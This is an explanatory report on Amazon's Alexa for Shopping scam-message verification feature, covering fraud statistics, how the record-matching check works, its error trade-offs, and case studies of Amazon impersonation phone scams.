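# Amazon's Alexa for Shopping check for scam messages

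## What Amazon announced and the fraud it responds to

On 2 September 2026 Amazon gave its US customers a way to check whether a message sent in Amazon's name is genuine. Customers describe the email, text or phone call to Alexa for Shopping, the AI shopping assistant in Amazon's app, on its website and on Echo Show smart speakers, which have screens. The assistant compares the description with Amazon's record of what it has sent and answers yes, no or unable to verify. This report refers to the feature, which Amazon calls its communication verification tool, as the Alexa check.

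PYMNTS's *Amazon Turns 360,000 Customer Checks Into Fraud Intelligence* reported that the launch covered US customers only. Amazon has promised to add other regions "over time" but has not named countries or dates. Almost any US customer can use the check, because the assistant is free to anyone signed in to an Amazon account and requires neither an Echo device nor Prime, Amazon's paid membership. People in other countries or without an Amazon account can forward suspicious messages to verify@amazon.com, which Amazon opened earlier in 2026.

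Scott Knapp, the vice president in charge of preventing fraud against buyers, argued in Amazon's announcement that scammers do well when people have no easy way to check a message. Amazon was still publicising the check in the autumn. In *PSA*, a 12 October post for the newsletter *this week in security*, Whittaker (2026) mentioned a recent message from Amazon telling customers about it.

### Alexa for Shopping

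Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, less than four months before adding the check for scam messages. The assistant merged Rufus, a shopping chatbot from 2024 that answered questions about products, with Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's general voice assistant. Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus, which more than 300 million customers had used in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*.

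Alexa for Shopping mainly helps customers shop. It compares products, shows up to a year of price history, tracks parcels, fills a cart, and can buy an item once the price drops to a level the customer has set. It also carries information between devices, so a customer can discuss a purchase on an Echo speaker one day and continue in the app the next. Amazon says it put the scam check in Alexa for Shopping because customers already use the assistant every day.

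Chain Store Age's trade report *Amazon verifies Alexa shopping communications* gives the assistant's release date as May 2025 and, a few paragraphs later, as May 2026. May 2026 is correct, since Amazon's launch text gives a completed total for the number of people who used Rufus in 2025.

### What the 360,000 figure counts

Amazon justified the check with a single number, saying that 360,000 customers contact its customer service every year to ask whether a message is really from Amazon. In *Amazon launches AI tool to help customers spot fake messages*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, Amazon's head of scam prevention, Abigail Bishop, said "over 360,000 customers" had asked "last year", which would be 2025. The announcement seems to have turned one year's count into an annual rate. Neither version specifies whether the customers were in the US or worldwide.

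Several outlets then changed the unit from customers to queries or messages. Retail Systems' *Amazon’s Alexa gains new scam detection capabilities* gives 360,000 queries a year, and Digital Commerce 360 gives roughly 360,000 inquiries. *What to Know About Amazon’s New Scam Detection Tool*, from AARP, the US organisation for people over 50, gives 360,000 messages. A customer who asks about three texts makes three queries, so the number of queries must be at least as large as the number of customers and could be much larger.

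The 360,000 people who asked customer service are a tiny share of Amazon's customers. If 300 million people used Rufus in 2025, 360,000 is equal to 0.12% of them, or about one in 830. This comparison is rough because the people who asked customer service may not have used Rufus. Including customers who never used Rufus would make the share even smaller.

The figure of 360,000 covers only customers who received a message, doubted it and contacted customer service. It leaves out people who recognised a crude fake and deleted it, as well as those Amazon would most want to reach, who believed a convincing fake and paid without asking. The figure therefore does not show that the fraud is rare. It also includes customers who were worried about a genuine message, and because Amazon has not published the split between real and fake, it cannot be read as a count of scams or victims.

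The figure does measure demand, since hundreds of thousands of people a year were already asking customer service this question before the assistant could handle it. Amazon has an obvious interest in moving these contacts from staff to software, although it does not give that as a reason.

### Impersonation scams, phishing and spoofing

Amazon's check is a response to impersonation scams, in which a criminal poses as a company, an official or some other party the victim trusts. US agencies usually call these "imposter scams."

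Phishing means sending fake messages that lead people to reveal passwords, payment details or other private information. A typical example is an email about a locked account that links to a copy of Amazon's sign-in page. Impersonation scams do not always involve phishing. A caller posing as Amazon may seek money directly by talking someone into buying gift cards, without ever asking for a password.

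Spoofing means falsifying the sender's address or phone number so that a contact appears to come from someone else. KSL explains that a scammer can make Amazon's own number appear on the customer's phone, so caller ID is weak evidence of who is calling. Spoofing also makes the common advice to check who sent a message before trusting it less reliable.

Amazon is a useful company for scammers to impersonate because so many people shop there. A criminal who sends a fake Amazon notice to random addresses will reach many real customers, as AARP points out, and they are more likely than other recipients to click. Mark Fetterhoff, a fraud adviser at AARP, calls the company "the low-hanging fruit" in AARP's *The Best Weapon Against Amazon-Related Scams?*.

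### US losses and Amazon's rank

The best national figures come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, and these scams made up almost a third of all fraud reports. Reported losses to criminals posing as businesses rose from $866 million in 2024 to nearly $1 billion in 2025, while losses to those posing as government agencies rose from $789 million to about $920 million.

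Within the business category, people lost the most money to scammers impersonating banks. Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert and persuade the victim to move money to "protect" it, so the victim can lose everything in the account. The FTC's national total therefore shows how serious business impersonation is, but it does not measure losses to fake Amazon messages, which the agency did not report separately for 2025.

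The FBI collects its own complaints and sorts them differently. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has no category for business impersonation. A fake Amazon contact could fall under either of two headings:

| FBI category, 2025 | What it covers | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing/spoofing | Unsolicited contacts that claim to be from a legitimate company and ask for personal, financial or login details | 191,561 | $215.8 million | about $1,100 |
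| Tech/customer support | Criminals posing as technical support or customer service | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | about $44,700 |

Part of the large gap between the averages may come from how the FBI sorts complaints. It assigns each one a single crime type, so a phishing email that leads to a long call with a fake support agent could be counted in the second row. The averages also include people who lost nothing. Adding the FBI's totals to the FTC's could count the same victim twice, since people can complain to both.

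Complaint figures are a poor count of fraud victims, because most victims don't file complaints and most people who report an Amazon impersonator have lost no money. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The Amazon figures are old, but between July 2020 and June 2021, about 96,000 people told the FTC that someone posing as Amazon had targeted them, and nearly 6,000 of them, or about 6%, said they had lost money. Their losses came to more than $27 million, with a median of about $1,000.

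In that period, about one in three people who reported a business impersonator said the impersonator posed as Amazon, far more than for any other company. Apple came next, with about 16,000 reports. By 2023, Amazon ranked second. The FTC counted about 52,000 reports of criminals impersonating Best Buy or its Geek Squad repair service, about 34,000 for Amazon and about 10,000 for PayPal. Microsoft and the sweepstakes company Publishers Clearing House ranked highest by money lost.

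Amazon may have moved back into first place since then. It led the July 2025 edition of the FTC's monthly *Top 50 Companies Receiving Consumer Sentinel Network Complaints* with 6,301 complaints, against 3,119 for Geek Squad, and the FTC filed both under "Business Imposters". Amazon led again in August, with 7,128 complaints under the same label, and in September, with 5,675, but the FTC filed the September complaints under "Online Shopping". The change of label suggests that Amazon evidently draws more than one kind of complaint, and some may concern late parcels or refunds. The lists therefore do not establish that criminals impersonate Amazon more than any other company, and the 2023 count remains the firmer evidence on that point.

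Based on the 2023 reports, the FTC argued that businesses should at least make it easier for customers to find out which communications are genuine, but warned that shifting responsibility onto customers was not a solution. The Alexa check fits the first part of that advice well, but it works only when a customer thinks to use it, which makes the second part harder to satisfy. Amazon also acts against scammers directly. According to Amazon (2025), it initiated takedowns of more than 55,000 phishing websites and 12,000 phone numbers in 2024.

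### What the fake messages claim

Amazon publishes regular summaries of the scams that customers report to it. In 2023, more than two-thirds of the reports worldwide involved a supposed problem with an order or with the customer's account. The order scams usually ask the customer to confirm or cancel a purchase they never made. The account scams claim there has been a billing fault or a break-in, and often threaten to suspend the account unless the customer acts at once.

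With either story, the scammer usually wants the customer's account information or payment details. Amazon (2025) found that 70% of the fraudulent activity customers reported in the second half of 2024 was aimed at these. Emails that imitated Amazon's branding were the most common approach, and phone calls came second.

The mix of scams changes quickly, though. In August 2024 nearly half of the reports worldwide concerned an order that did not exist; by November 66% of the scams concerned an account issue. In the United Kingdom, phone calls overtook email in March 2025 after rising 71% in a single month, and Amazon thought the scammers were probably trying to get around detection systems. Worldwide, attempts to trick customers into making a payment rose from 28% of reports in April to 38% in May, while attempts to get into their accounts fell from 37% to 29%.

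Amazon gives these percentages without the number of reports behind them, so a scam's share can fall even as the scam becomes more common. The percentages also cover only scams that people noticed and reported, and the latest figures predate the Alexa check by more than a year. AARP's list of current Amazon scams covers the period since the launch. It opens with texts about fake product recalls and emails announcing a Prime renewal at an unusually high price.

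## How the Alexa check reaches an answer

The Alexa check relies on record matching, which tests whether a message is genuine by looking for it in the supposed sender's log of sent messages. A scam message will be missing from Amazon's log even if it copies Amazon's logo, wording and phone number perfectly. But the customer usually describes the message instead of sharing it, so the assistant has to find the right entry, or establish that there isn't one, from what a worried person remembers and chooses to type.

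Amazon published its fullest account of the process for the US launch. The check has since reached Europe. *Amazon Alexa für Shopping prüft jetzt verdächtige Nachrichten* (Hesse, 2026) reported its arrival in Germany on 2 December, and *Alexa per lo Shopping ora verifica se i messaggi Amazon sono veri* (Dosi, 2026) reported its arrival in Italy three days later.

### What the customer tells the assistant

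App users tap the small blue "a" at the bottom right of the screen, according to AARP, and browser users log in and click the "Alexa for Shopping" button at the top. They then explain in ordinary language where the message came from, when it arrived and what it said.

The sample questions vary a good deal in how much of this they include. Amazon published five in its announcement. The Verge's *Amazon’s AI assistant can now spot fake emails from the company* included another Amazon example, about a one-time passcode (a short code Amazon sends so a customer can approve one sign-in or transaction). AARP suggested one about renewing Prime.

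| Subject of the question | Channel | Sender details | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery problem | Text | None | "Yesterday" |
| Prime membership | Email | None | None |
| Refund | Phone call | "Someone saying they're from Amazon" | None |
| Package | Text | A phone number | None |
| Locked account | WhatsApp | None | None |
| One-time passcode | Text | 98626 | Between four and five o'clock |
| Prime renewal (AARP) | Email | An amazon1.com address | Noon that day |

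Only one of the five questions in Amazon's announcement includes a time, and only one includes a number. The question about Prime membership includes only the channel and the topic. A long-standing member may have received dozens of emails about it, so the assistant must either ask for more detail or guess which email the customer means.

AARP says the assistant may ask the customer follow-up questions, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that it may request more details when it cannot reach a conclusion. Neither source gives an example, so it is unclear how often this happens or which missing detail triggers it. A customer can save time by starting with the sender's full address or number, the time the message arrived and a sentence or two of its actual wording.

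Customers should leave secrets such as passcodes out of their questions. The assistant can look for a passcode text without the code. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* advises people not to share information they don't want Amazon to use, and points them to a page where they can review their past conversations.

### Comparing the description with the record

Amazon says it uses AI to compare the message's sender, content, timing and formatting with its record of billions of messages from Amazon teams around the world. Some of these features are stronger evidence than others.

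An amazon1.com address is strong evidence that an email is fake, unless the customer mistyped the address. An address or phone number that appears to be Amazon's is much weaker evidence that a message is real, because scammers can spoof both. Amazon's Abigail Bishop told KSL that for calls "it's not just the number" that matters but also the other information about the contact. KSL reported that the assistant could expose a spoofed call because the record would show that nobody at Amazon had placed it.

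Timing narrows the search, but only roughly. Amazon knows when it sent a message, but the customer only knows when it arrived. These times are normally seconds apart, but a phone that was off overnight can receive an evening text the next morning. People also misremember times. The assistant has to allow some margin, and a wider margin lets in more unrelated messages. If Amazon sent a busy customer ten messages spread evenly over 16 hours, a half-hour window would contain 0.3 messages on average, while "yesterday" would contain all ten. The assistant would then have to rely mostly on content to tell them apart.

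Most customers will paraphrase the message. In *New Amazon tool helps shoppers spot fake package delivery texts* (Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann, 2026), one shopper said, "I've seen the delayed packages message, yeah." As a query, this would give the assistant a topic but no sender, date or wording. Amazon sends genuine notices about late parcels, so the assistant cannot tell a real message from an imitation by topic alone.

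Amazon lists formatting among the features the check compares, but does not ask customers to describe it. Pasting in the full text would reveal some of the formatting, speaking to an Echo device would reveal almost none, and a screenshot would reveal the most. Amazon's announcement of the check does not mention screenshots, though the company says its older Rufus assistant already accepted photographs for shopping questions on iPhones. For a short spoken or typed question, the comparison probably relies on the other three features.

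### The three answers

Within seconds, the assistant gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Amazon's published wording | What the customer also receives |
|---|---|---|
| From Amazon | "Yes, this message is an official Amazon communication." | The message's type, source, date and time, with tips on securing the account |
| Not from Amazon | "This message does not appear to match any official Amazon communication" | Advice to check orders in the app, contact Amazon through its support page, and avoid replying or clicking links |
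| Unable to verify | None published in full | Steps for asking again with more specific information, or for using verify@amazon.com |

When the answer is yes, the security tips include setting up a passkey, which replaces the password with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN, and two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. Amazon adds safety advice to every reply, such as a reminder that it never asks for passwords or passcodes over the phone. It also reports every message that customers ask about to its enforcement team.

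A yes means the assistant has found an entry that appears to match the customer's message. The customer can compare the date and time in the reply with those of the message on the screen. If the reply describes an email from 9 a.m. and the suspicious one arrived at 3 p.m., the assistant may have matched it to a similar but genuine email.

A "no" means that the check found no entry for the message, which is harder to interpret than a "yes". Amazon may never have sent the message, or the customer may have described a real one badly. Amazon allows for this by ending its published sentence with "based on the information provided", but its short label for the answer, "not from Amazon", omits this qualification. Bishop went further when she told KSL that the assistant would say "definitively" whether a message was from Amazon, which leaves out the third answer. Only the qualified sentence is accurate,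 and Amazon would serve customers better by using it everywhere.

It is also unclear when the assistant answers no and when it answers "unable to verify." If a customer asks about "a text last week" and nothing in the log fits, the assistant could reasonably give either answer. Amazon has not said how much detail the assistant needs before it treats a failed search as a no. In either case, customers can follow ConsumerAffairs' advice for unverified messages, which is to ignore any link or phone number in the message and open the Amazon app or type the website's address instead.

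### A passcode text from 98626

In the example The Verge relayed, a customer asks whether Amazon has just texted a passcode from the number 98626, and gives an approximate time. This query is much better than most of Amazon's samples because it includes the channel, sender, subject and time.

A careful customer might start by checking the sender's number without help, but the result could mislead them because a large company can send texts from several numbers. Amazon's *About Security Codes* tells people who are missing a code to make sure they have not blocked 35213, which it identifies as the number for Amazon messages. A customer who read this could conclude that a text from 98626 was fake. Amazon is in a far better position than the customer to know which numbers it uses.

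Passcode texts tend to repeat the same short sentence with a different code, so the wording helps less than usual in telling one from another. The assistant would therefore have to look for a passcode text that Amazon sent to this customer around the stated time, and then check whether it came from 98626.

If the assistant found a matching passcode text in the log, it should confirm the text and give its source, date and time. If the log showed no passcode text that afternoon, the assistant should answer no. A log entry for a passcode text at the right time but from a different number would be harder to interpret, because the customer might have misread the number or a scammer might have sent a fake at about the same moment. The assistant should not say yes in that case, since Amazon's stated policy is to confirm only when it is "completely certain".

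The word "just" in the customer's question means the log must include very recent messages. Passcodes expire quickly, so people will ask about them within a minute or two. If new entries took ten minutes to appear, the assistant would fail to find genuine passcodes when customers asked about them. Amazon has not published how long new entries take to appear.

Even a correct yes from Alexa would show only that Amazon sent the code. Amazon's *About Multi-Factor Authentication* warns that a passcode the customer did not request can mean that someone else has their password.

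### What Amazon has not disclosed

Amazon has told customers which features it compares and what answers to expect, but not how it matches a loose description to a real message. Customers rarely quote a message word for word, so an exact search would fail on almost every query. The assistant must therefore accept inexact matches, and the degree of similarity it requires determines how many real messages it confirms and how many fakes it wrongly confirms.

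Amazon has not said how far back the log goes. Its phrase "every communication it has sent" suggests that there is no cut-off, but it gives no start date and doesn't say how long it keeps entries. This matters more for an old email about a refund than for a text that arrived five minutes ago, because the assistant could not distinguish a genuine email that had dropped out of the log from one that Amazon never sent. Whittaker describes the Message Center, a page in the customer's account, as holding a record of every time Amazon has contacted the customer by phone, email or text. Amazon has not said whether the assistant searches that record.

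The phrase "completely certain" is the least clear part of the account. Amazon could be close to certain if it had the whole email, including the technical data sent with it. It cannot be that certain about "a text about a delivery problem yesterday", because a fake text could fit those words as well as a real one. Either Amazon uses the phrase loosely to mean a high threshold, or the assistant does not confirm most vague descriptions. However, Amazon's help page for the assistant as a whole warns that it "may not always get things right".

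It is also unknown whether a language model or a fixed rule makes the final decision. What Amazon has published would fit at least two designs:

- **A fixed rule decides.** A language model picks the sender, subject and time out of the customer's sentence and passes them to an ordinary database search. The system then confirms the message only if, say, all three details agree with exactly one entry.
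- **A language model decides.** The system retrieves several possible entries, and the model reads them alongside the customer's description and judges whether one of them is the same message.

A fixed rule would be easier to audit, because the same details would always produce the same answer. It could still give a wrong answer if the model misread the customer, for example by taking "around 4" to mean four in the morning. A model that made the decision itself could handle paraphrase and missing details better, but its answer might change with the customer's phrasing. Amazon's statement that the technology "uses AI to compare" the message with the record is consistent with either design.

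The available information about the models does not show how the check reaches an answer. In a 2025 article about Rufus, to which it later added a note about the name change, Amazon said the assistant used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom model. The custom model used knowledge from Amazon's product catalogue, customer reviews, customers' questions and answers, and the web. All the models ran through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and a router chose among them for each query based on capability, speed and answer quality.

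That article predates the Alexa check, and Amazon may have changed the models since. None of the sources it lists for the custom model is a log of messages to customers, so it seems fairly clear that Amazon connected the assistant to that log separately. A language model's training data can't show whether Amazon texted a particular person this afternoon. If the connection failed and the model answered anyway, its answer would be based on the message's wording, and the customer might not notice.

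### AARP's test and the evidence on wording

AARP tried the check with an email its staff had made up. The assistant replied, "This email was not from Amazon — it is a scam." It added that the email appeared to be a phishing attempt, and told AARP to delete it and forward it to stop-spoofing@amazon.com.

The assistant was right that the email had not come from Amazon, but wrong to call it a scam, because nobody had sent it. The reply was also much firmer than Amazon's published wording, "does not appear to match", which would have been true even of an imaginary email.

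The reply AARP received differs from Amazon's published sentence, which suggests that Amazon either has several templates or lets a language model write the answer, rather than filling in one fixed template. The reply does not show how the assistant reached its conclusion. An invented email is missing from the log, but it may also read like a typical scam, so a chatbot with no access to the log could have rejected it too. AARP did not print the email's wording, so readers cannot judge how obvious a fake it was.

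A single invented email is also the easiest kind of case. The test included neither a genuine Amazon message, to show whether the assistant could find one, nor a close copy of a real message, which would have been much harder to catch. Other coverage adds little on these points. KSL relied on its interview with Bishop, while Whittaker welcomed the check and explained how to use it but did not report testing it himself. Hesse advised German readers not to rely on the AI's assessment alone when a message claims an urgent payment problem, and considers it safer to look directly in the account.

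There is better evidence of how the same assistant handles differences in wording, but it comes from another task. In July 2026 the Center for Law and the Economy, a policy research group co-founded by the former FTC chair Lina Khan, published a report on how shopping assistants answer questions about where products come from. According to PPC Land, researchers asked Alexa for Shopping for items such as boots or fly-fishing reels "made in the USA", and the assistant said it had no access to that information. When they asked for products "in the USA", it produced a list. The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute found the same pattern when it repeated the exercise. Amazon denied intentionally withholding this information and said it was working to improve the assistant's answers about where products come from.

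The finding is relevant because customers reach the scam check through the same assistant. It shows that a trivial change of phrasing can keep the assistant from providing information it has. A customer who asks "Is this text real?" might be told that the assistant cannot verify it, while one who asks "Did Amazon text me at noon?" gets a yes.

The study does not support a stronger conclusion about the scam check. The researchers did the study before Amazon launched the check and did not ask about messages. Product origin is also a less clear-cut subject than Amazon's own correspondence, since some listings described the same item as both domestic and imported. The assistant failed by refusing to answer, so if the same weakness affected the scam check, the most likely result would be too many "unable to verify" replies. These are inconvenient but much less dangerous than confirming a fake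 message as genuine. Anyone with an Amazon account could test for this weakness by asking about one genuine message in ten different ways.

### The cost of caution

The check can make two kinds of serious error, declaring a fake message genuine (a false confirmation) or a genuine message fake (a false alarm). Amazon tries to avoid false confirmations by saying yes only when "completely certain". This is sensible because a customer who trusts a fake that Alexa confirmed may lose a great deal of money, while one who doesn't get a yes can usually look in their account instead.

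A sensible check would confirm a message only if the probability that it is genuine exceeds *L* ÷ (*L* + *d*), where *L* is the loss from a false confirmation and *d* is the cost of failing to confirm a genuine message. Suppose a false confirmation costs $1,000, about the median loss in the FTC's older Amazon figures, and an unnecessary extra check takes a dollar's worth of the customer's time. The threshold is then 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%.

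A cautious check also fails to confirm some genuine messages. Amazon has published no accuracy figures, so the numbers in this second example are invented. Suppose customers ask about 1,000 messages, of which 300 are genuine and 700 are fake, and the check confirms 90% of the genuine messages and 0.1% of the fakes. It would confirm 270 genuine messages and, on average, 0.7 fakes, so 99.7% of its confirmations would be right. It would fail to confirm the other 30 genuine messages.

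The remaining 729.3 messages get a no or an "unable to verify". Thirty of them are genuine, which is about 4%. The general formulas are:

Share of yes answers that are right = *gc* ÷ [*gc* + (1 − *g*)*f*]

Share of unconfirmed messages that are genuine = *g*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*g*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *g* is the share of queries that are about genuine messages, *c* is the share of genuine messages the check confirms, and *f* is the share of fake messages it confirms.

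Amazon can move the balance by changing how much similarity it demands before saying yes. The next table keeps the same 1,000 messages and compares the original example with a stricter and a looser version of the check:

| Version of the check | Genuine messages confirmed | Fakes confirmed | Yes answers that are right | Unconfirmed messages that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (*c* = 50%, *f* = 0.01%) | 150 | 0.07 | 99.95% | 17.6% |
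| Original (*c* = 90%, *f* = 0.1%) | 270 | 0.7 | 99.7% | 4.1% |
| Looser (*c* = 98%, *f* = 1%) | 294 | 7 | 97.7% | 0.9% |

Moving from the original to the stricter version would prevent about 0.6 false confirmations and leave another 120 genuine messages unconfirmed. If a false confirmation costs $1,000 and an unconfirmed genuine message costs $1, the change is still worthwhile, because it avoids about $600 in losses and adds $120. It would not be worthwhile if customers got so many unhelpful answers that they stopped using the check, because they would then lose its protection against fakes too.

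The results also depend on how many of the messages people ask about are genuine. If only 100 of the 1,000 messages were genuine, the original version's yes answers would still be right 99% of the time, and about 1% of the unconfirmed messages would be genuine. If 700 were genuine, 19% of the unconfirmed messages would be genuine. Customers could therefore judge how much weight to give an answer other than yes if they knew the split between real and fake messages, which Amazon has not published.

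The answer that the 30 unconfirmed genuine messages receive also matters. If the assistant says it can't verify them, the customer has reason to check another way. If it says they are not from Amazon, it raises false alarms, some of which could cost customers money. KSL interviewed a customer, Renee Stevens, whose account a criminal had used to order a $2,000 laptop. She found out from a genuine Amazon alert telling her to change her passwords. If an assistant had told her, in the confident terms AARP received, that the alert was a scam and that she should delete it, the criminal would have had more time in her account.

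Rewording a query can get a genuine message confirmed when the first attempt failed, but customers who ask again should add facts, not just keep asking until they get a yes. If each of the 700 fakes were checked five times, with a separate 0.1% risk of a false confirmation each time, the expected number of false confirmations would rise from 0.7 to about 3.5.

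## Phone calls about orders nobody placed

In a fake-order call, the caller claims to be from Amazon and asks the customer to confirm an expensive purchase they never made. Amazon's Abigail Bishop told AARP that criminals use the customer's surprise to create false urgency, and that this old scam remains common because it works.

The scammer then makes the problem seem real. In a report to the Better Business Bureau (2025), someone in New York described returning a voicemail from "Amazon" about a $999 iPhone. The man who answered gave an Albany address where the phone was supposedly being sent. He asked who else could use the account, and whether the customer had ever lost a phone or opened the account on public Wi-Fi. Many people could find an explanation in their answers for a theft that never happened.

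The caller may then ask for a password or card details, or offer to fix the problem by controlling the customer's computer over the internet, known as remote access. The FTC's *Amazon impersonators* (2021) warned that remote access can expose bank accounts. It also described callers who say that hackers have broken into the customer's Amazon account and that only gift cards can protect it. The scammer gets the money once the customer reads out the number and PIN on the back of a card.

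In the most costly version, the caller says criminals have used the customer's identity for a more serious crime, such as money laundering, and transfers the call to a supposed federal agent. Military Consumer, a US government website for service members, warns that victims end up draining their bank or retirement accounts.

### The Cowles case

The personal-finance writer Charlotte Cowles lost $50,000 to a call of this kind on 31 October 2023. She wrote in *The Day I Put $50,000 in a Shoe Box* (The Cut, February 2024) that her phone rang at about 12:30 p.m. and the caller ID showed Amazon. A woman who called herself Krista asked whether Cowles had spent $8,000 on MacBooks and iPads.

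Cowles checked her Amazon account and found only diapers and groceries. Krista said the purchases were on her business account. When Cowles replied that she didn't have one, Krista said the system showed two. Krista gave her a case number and suggested that she check her credit cards, which looked normal. She also offered to connect Cowles to an FTC official who worked with Amazon.

The "official", Calvin Mitchell, read out her address, her date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number. According to Deseret News, he told her that 22 bank accounts, nine vehicles and four properties were registered in her name, and that there were warrants for her arrest in Maryland and Texas. He forbade her to tell her husband, and she deleted the texts she had just sent him. Mitchell also asked how much money she had. She had about $80,000.

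He passed her to a third caller, Michael Sarano, who claimed to work for the CIA. Cowles said she had no reason to believe him. According to Market Realist's *How a Finance Columnist Fell for an Amazon Scam and Lost $50,000* (2024), Sarano told her to look up the FTC's main number on its official website and hang up, and said he would call her from that number. The number then appeared on her screen. When she asked how she could know he wasn't spoofing it, he said nobody could spoof a government number.

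Sarano told her the government would freeze her assets for a year, so she should withdraw enough cash to live on. He listened through the phone in her pocket while a bank teller gave her $50,000 and a sheet warning about scams. He then persuaded her to hand the cash to a supposed undercover agent. At around 6 p.m. she put it through the back window of a car outside her home. Later that night she realised she had been scammed, told her husband and called the police.

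The banking writer Patrick McKenzie found the scene at the bank implausible and spent almost a year checking it. His article *Two Americas, one bank branch, and $50,000 cash* reports that New York magazine told him it had reviewed the withdrawal, her texts, recordings of the calls and her statement to the police. McKenzie then obtained the police report, which recorded her saying on the day of the fraud that she had withdrawn the money from a Bank of America branch in Brooklyn at 3:10 p.m. He had already identified that branch as the only one that fitted her description.

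The police report is the best evidence for the case because it predates the article by more than three months. McKenzie vouches only for the banking, so the details of the conversations still depend on Cowles's account and the recordings the magazine reviewed.

### Where a check could have stopped the fraud

The Alexa check came almost three years too late for Cowles, but her story suggests it could have helped most in the first few minutes of the call. She already had her Amazon account open, so she could have stayed on the line and asked Alexa whether Amazon was calling her.

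When the order history contradicted Krista's story about the purchases, she said they were on another account. A missing entry in Amazon's call record would have contradicted her claim to work for Amazon. She might have had a reply to that too, perhaps that the fraud team used a separate phone system, but that lie would have been harder to sustain.

Amazon's record could not have shown whether Mitchell was an FTC investigator. But Cowles spoke to him only because Krista transferred her, so asking Amazon about the 12:30 call would still have exposed him. She could have asked at any time before 6 p.m.

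Sarano's call from the FTC's number imitated a real safety check. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) advises people to hang up and call the organisation on a number they know is real. Cowles found the real number and would have reached the FTC by dialling it. Instead, Sarano called her, and the number shown on an incoming call doesn't prove who is calling.

The bank had another chance to stop the scam, but Cowles told McKenzie that nobody there asked why she wanted the cash. He thinks the staff saw a well-off customer managing her own money. She then had the $50,000 for almost three hours before the car came. Her husband, a friend or a lawyer could have stopped her in that time, which is presumably why the callers had told her not to speak to anyone.

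### Why a call record can answer what caller ID cannot

Caller ID shows only the information sent with a call, and the FTC's *Phone Scams* (2025) warns that scammers can make it show any name or number.

When Amazon phones a customer, its systems can log the number dialled, the time and the reason. A scammer's call creates no entry in that log, whatever number appears on the customer's screen, and the scammer could not add one without breaking into Amazon's systems. This is why the check can, as KSL reported, expose a scam call that displays Amazon's real number.

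Calls are easier to check than texts in one respect, because the customer's phone lists the exact minute of each call. But a call leaves no wording to compare, so the time matters more. Amazon's sample question about a refund call doesn't include a time. "Did Amazon call me at 2:14 p.m. today?" is a much better question. If Amazon phoned a customer about a refund on Monday and a scammer did the same on Tuesday, the sample question would fit both calls, and a yes could make the scammer more convincing.

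The record also has to be complete and current. Amazon has not said whether the record includes calls from outside contractors or delivery drivers. If it doesn't, the check could label a driver's genuine call as fake. The same could happen during any genuine call if Amazon's systems log calls only after they end.

Who placed the call also matters. Krebs on Security (2020), a security news site, described a bank customer who left a suspicious caller on hold and used another phone to ask his bank whether it was on the other line with him. A scammer could defeat this kind of test by phoning the bank at the same time and posing as the customer. An employee who saw that open call under the customer's name might then confirm that the bank was talking to him. Amazon can avoid this mistake by counting only calls that it placed to the customer.

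### When the customer makes the call

Some scammers get the customer to call them instead of calling the customer. Knutsson (2026), in *Fake Amazon invoice scam uses $988 iPad order as bait*, described a fake Amazon invoice that charges $988.18 for an iPad and lists the same support number three times. The recipient panics and calls the number. Amazon then has no outgoing call to look up, but it can still check whether it sent the invoice.

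In June 2026, the security company Malwarebytes found a similar campaign, with invoices that imitated Amazon, PayPal and Geek Squad. Some of the templates still had blanks for the price and phone number (*We found this fake-invoice campaign while scammers were still building it*, 2026). Scammers can therefore put a new number into an old invoice, which weakens any defence that relies on a list of known scam numbers. Checking Amazon's record works from the first day of a campaign, because a fake invoice won't be in it.

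A customer with such an invoice should ask Alexa about the email before calling anyone. Once the call has started, the check can't easily answer "Am I talking to Amazon?", because a call the customer placed wouldn't appear among Amazon's outgoing calls even if it reached Amazon's real support line. Alexa should reply that it can't verify the call and ask where the customer found the number. Amazon has not said what Alexa does in this situation.

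People can also find a scammer's number by searching the web. AARP's *Fraud Wars* describes Mary Ellen Strange, a 76-year-old widow in Indiana who hung up on a fake Amazon call in June 2024. She later began to worry that someone really had got into her account, so she searched the web for Amazon's fraud unit and called the number that came up. It belonged to scammers, who took about $378,000 from her in two months. With the Alexa check, she could have used her own Amazon account, rather than a web search, to find out about the first call.

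| How the conversation began | What Amazon can look up | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer answered a call | Whether Amazon called at that time | Ask about the call, giving the exact time |
| The customer received a voicemail | Whether Amazon made the call that left it | Ask about the voicemail before calling back |
| The customer received an invoice with a phone number | Whether Amazon sent the email | Ask about the email and ignore the number |
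| The customer found a number through a web search | No message or outgoing call | Hang up and contact Amazon through its app |
| "Amazon" transferred the call to a federal agent | Only the original call | Hang up and ask about the original call |

FTC data give a rough idea of how often a record of outgoing calls could help. Among people aged 60 and over who reported losing at least $10,000 to a business or government impostor in 2024, 41% said the scam began with a phone call, 15% with an online ad or pop-up and 13% with an email. Even if every impersonated organisation had a check like Amazon's, looking up the first call could have exposed at most about two-fifths of these scams. Amazon's check alone could have exposed fewer, because many of the callers posed as banks, technology companies or government agencies.

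### Pressure and isolation

Alexa answers within seconds, but the victim has to think of asking while a scammer is trying to prevent it. The FTC concludes from consumers' reports that a phone call is still the best way to increase fear and urgency, and that scammers keep people on the line partly so they can't talk to someone calmer. Police guidance in Montgomery County's *Phone Scams* also says callers go to great lengths to keep victims from hanging up. This evidence comes from reported cases, not experiments, so it cannot show how much pausing to check reduces the chance of a loss.

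Both cases fit the pattern closely. In *Financial advice columnist shares warning about phone scams*, Cowles told Tuchman (2024) that the fraud unfolded gradually over five hours on the phone. The supposed FTC officer in Strange's case usually called her two or three times a day, knew when her Pilates class ended, and demanded complete secrecy.

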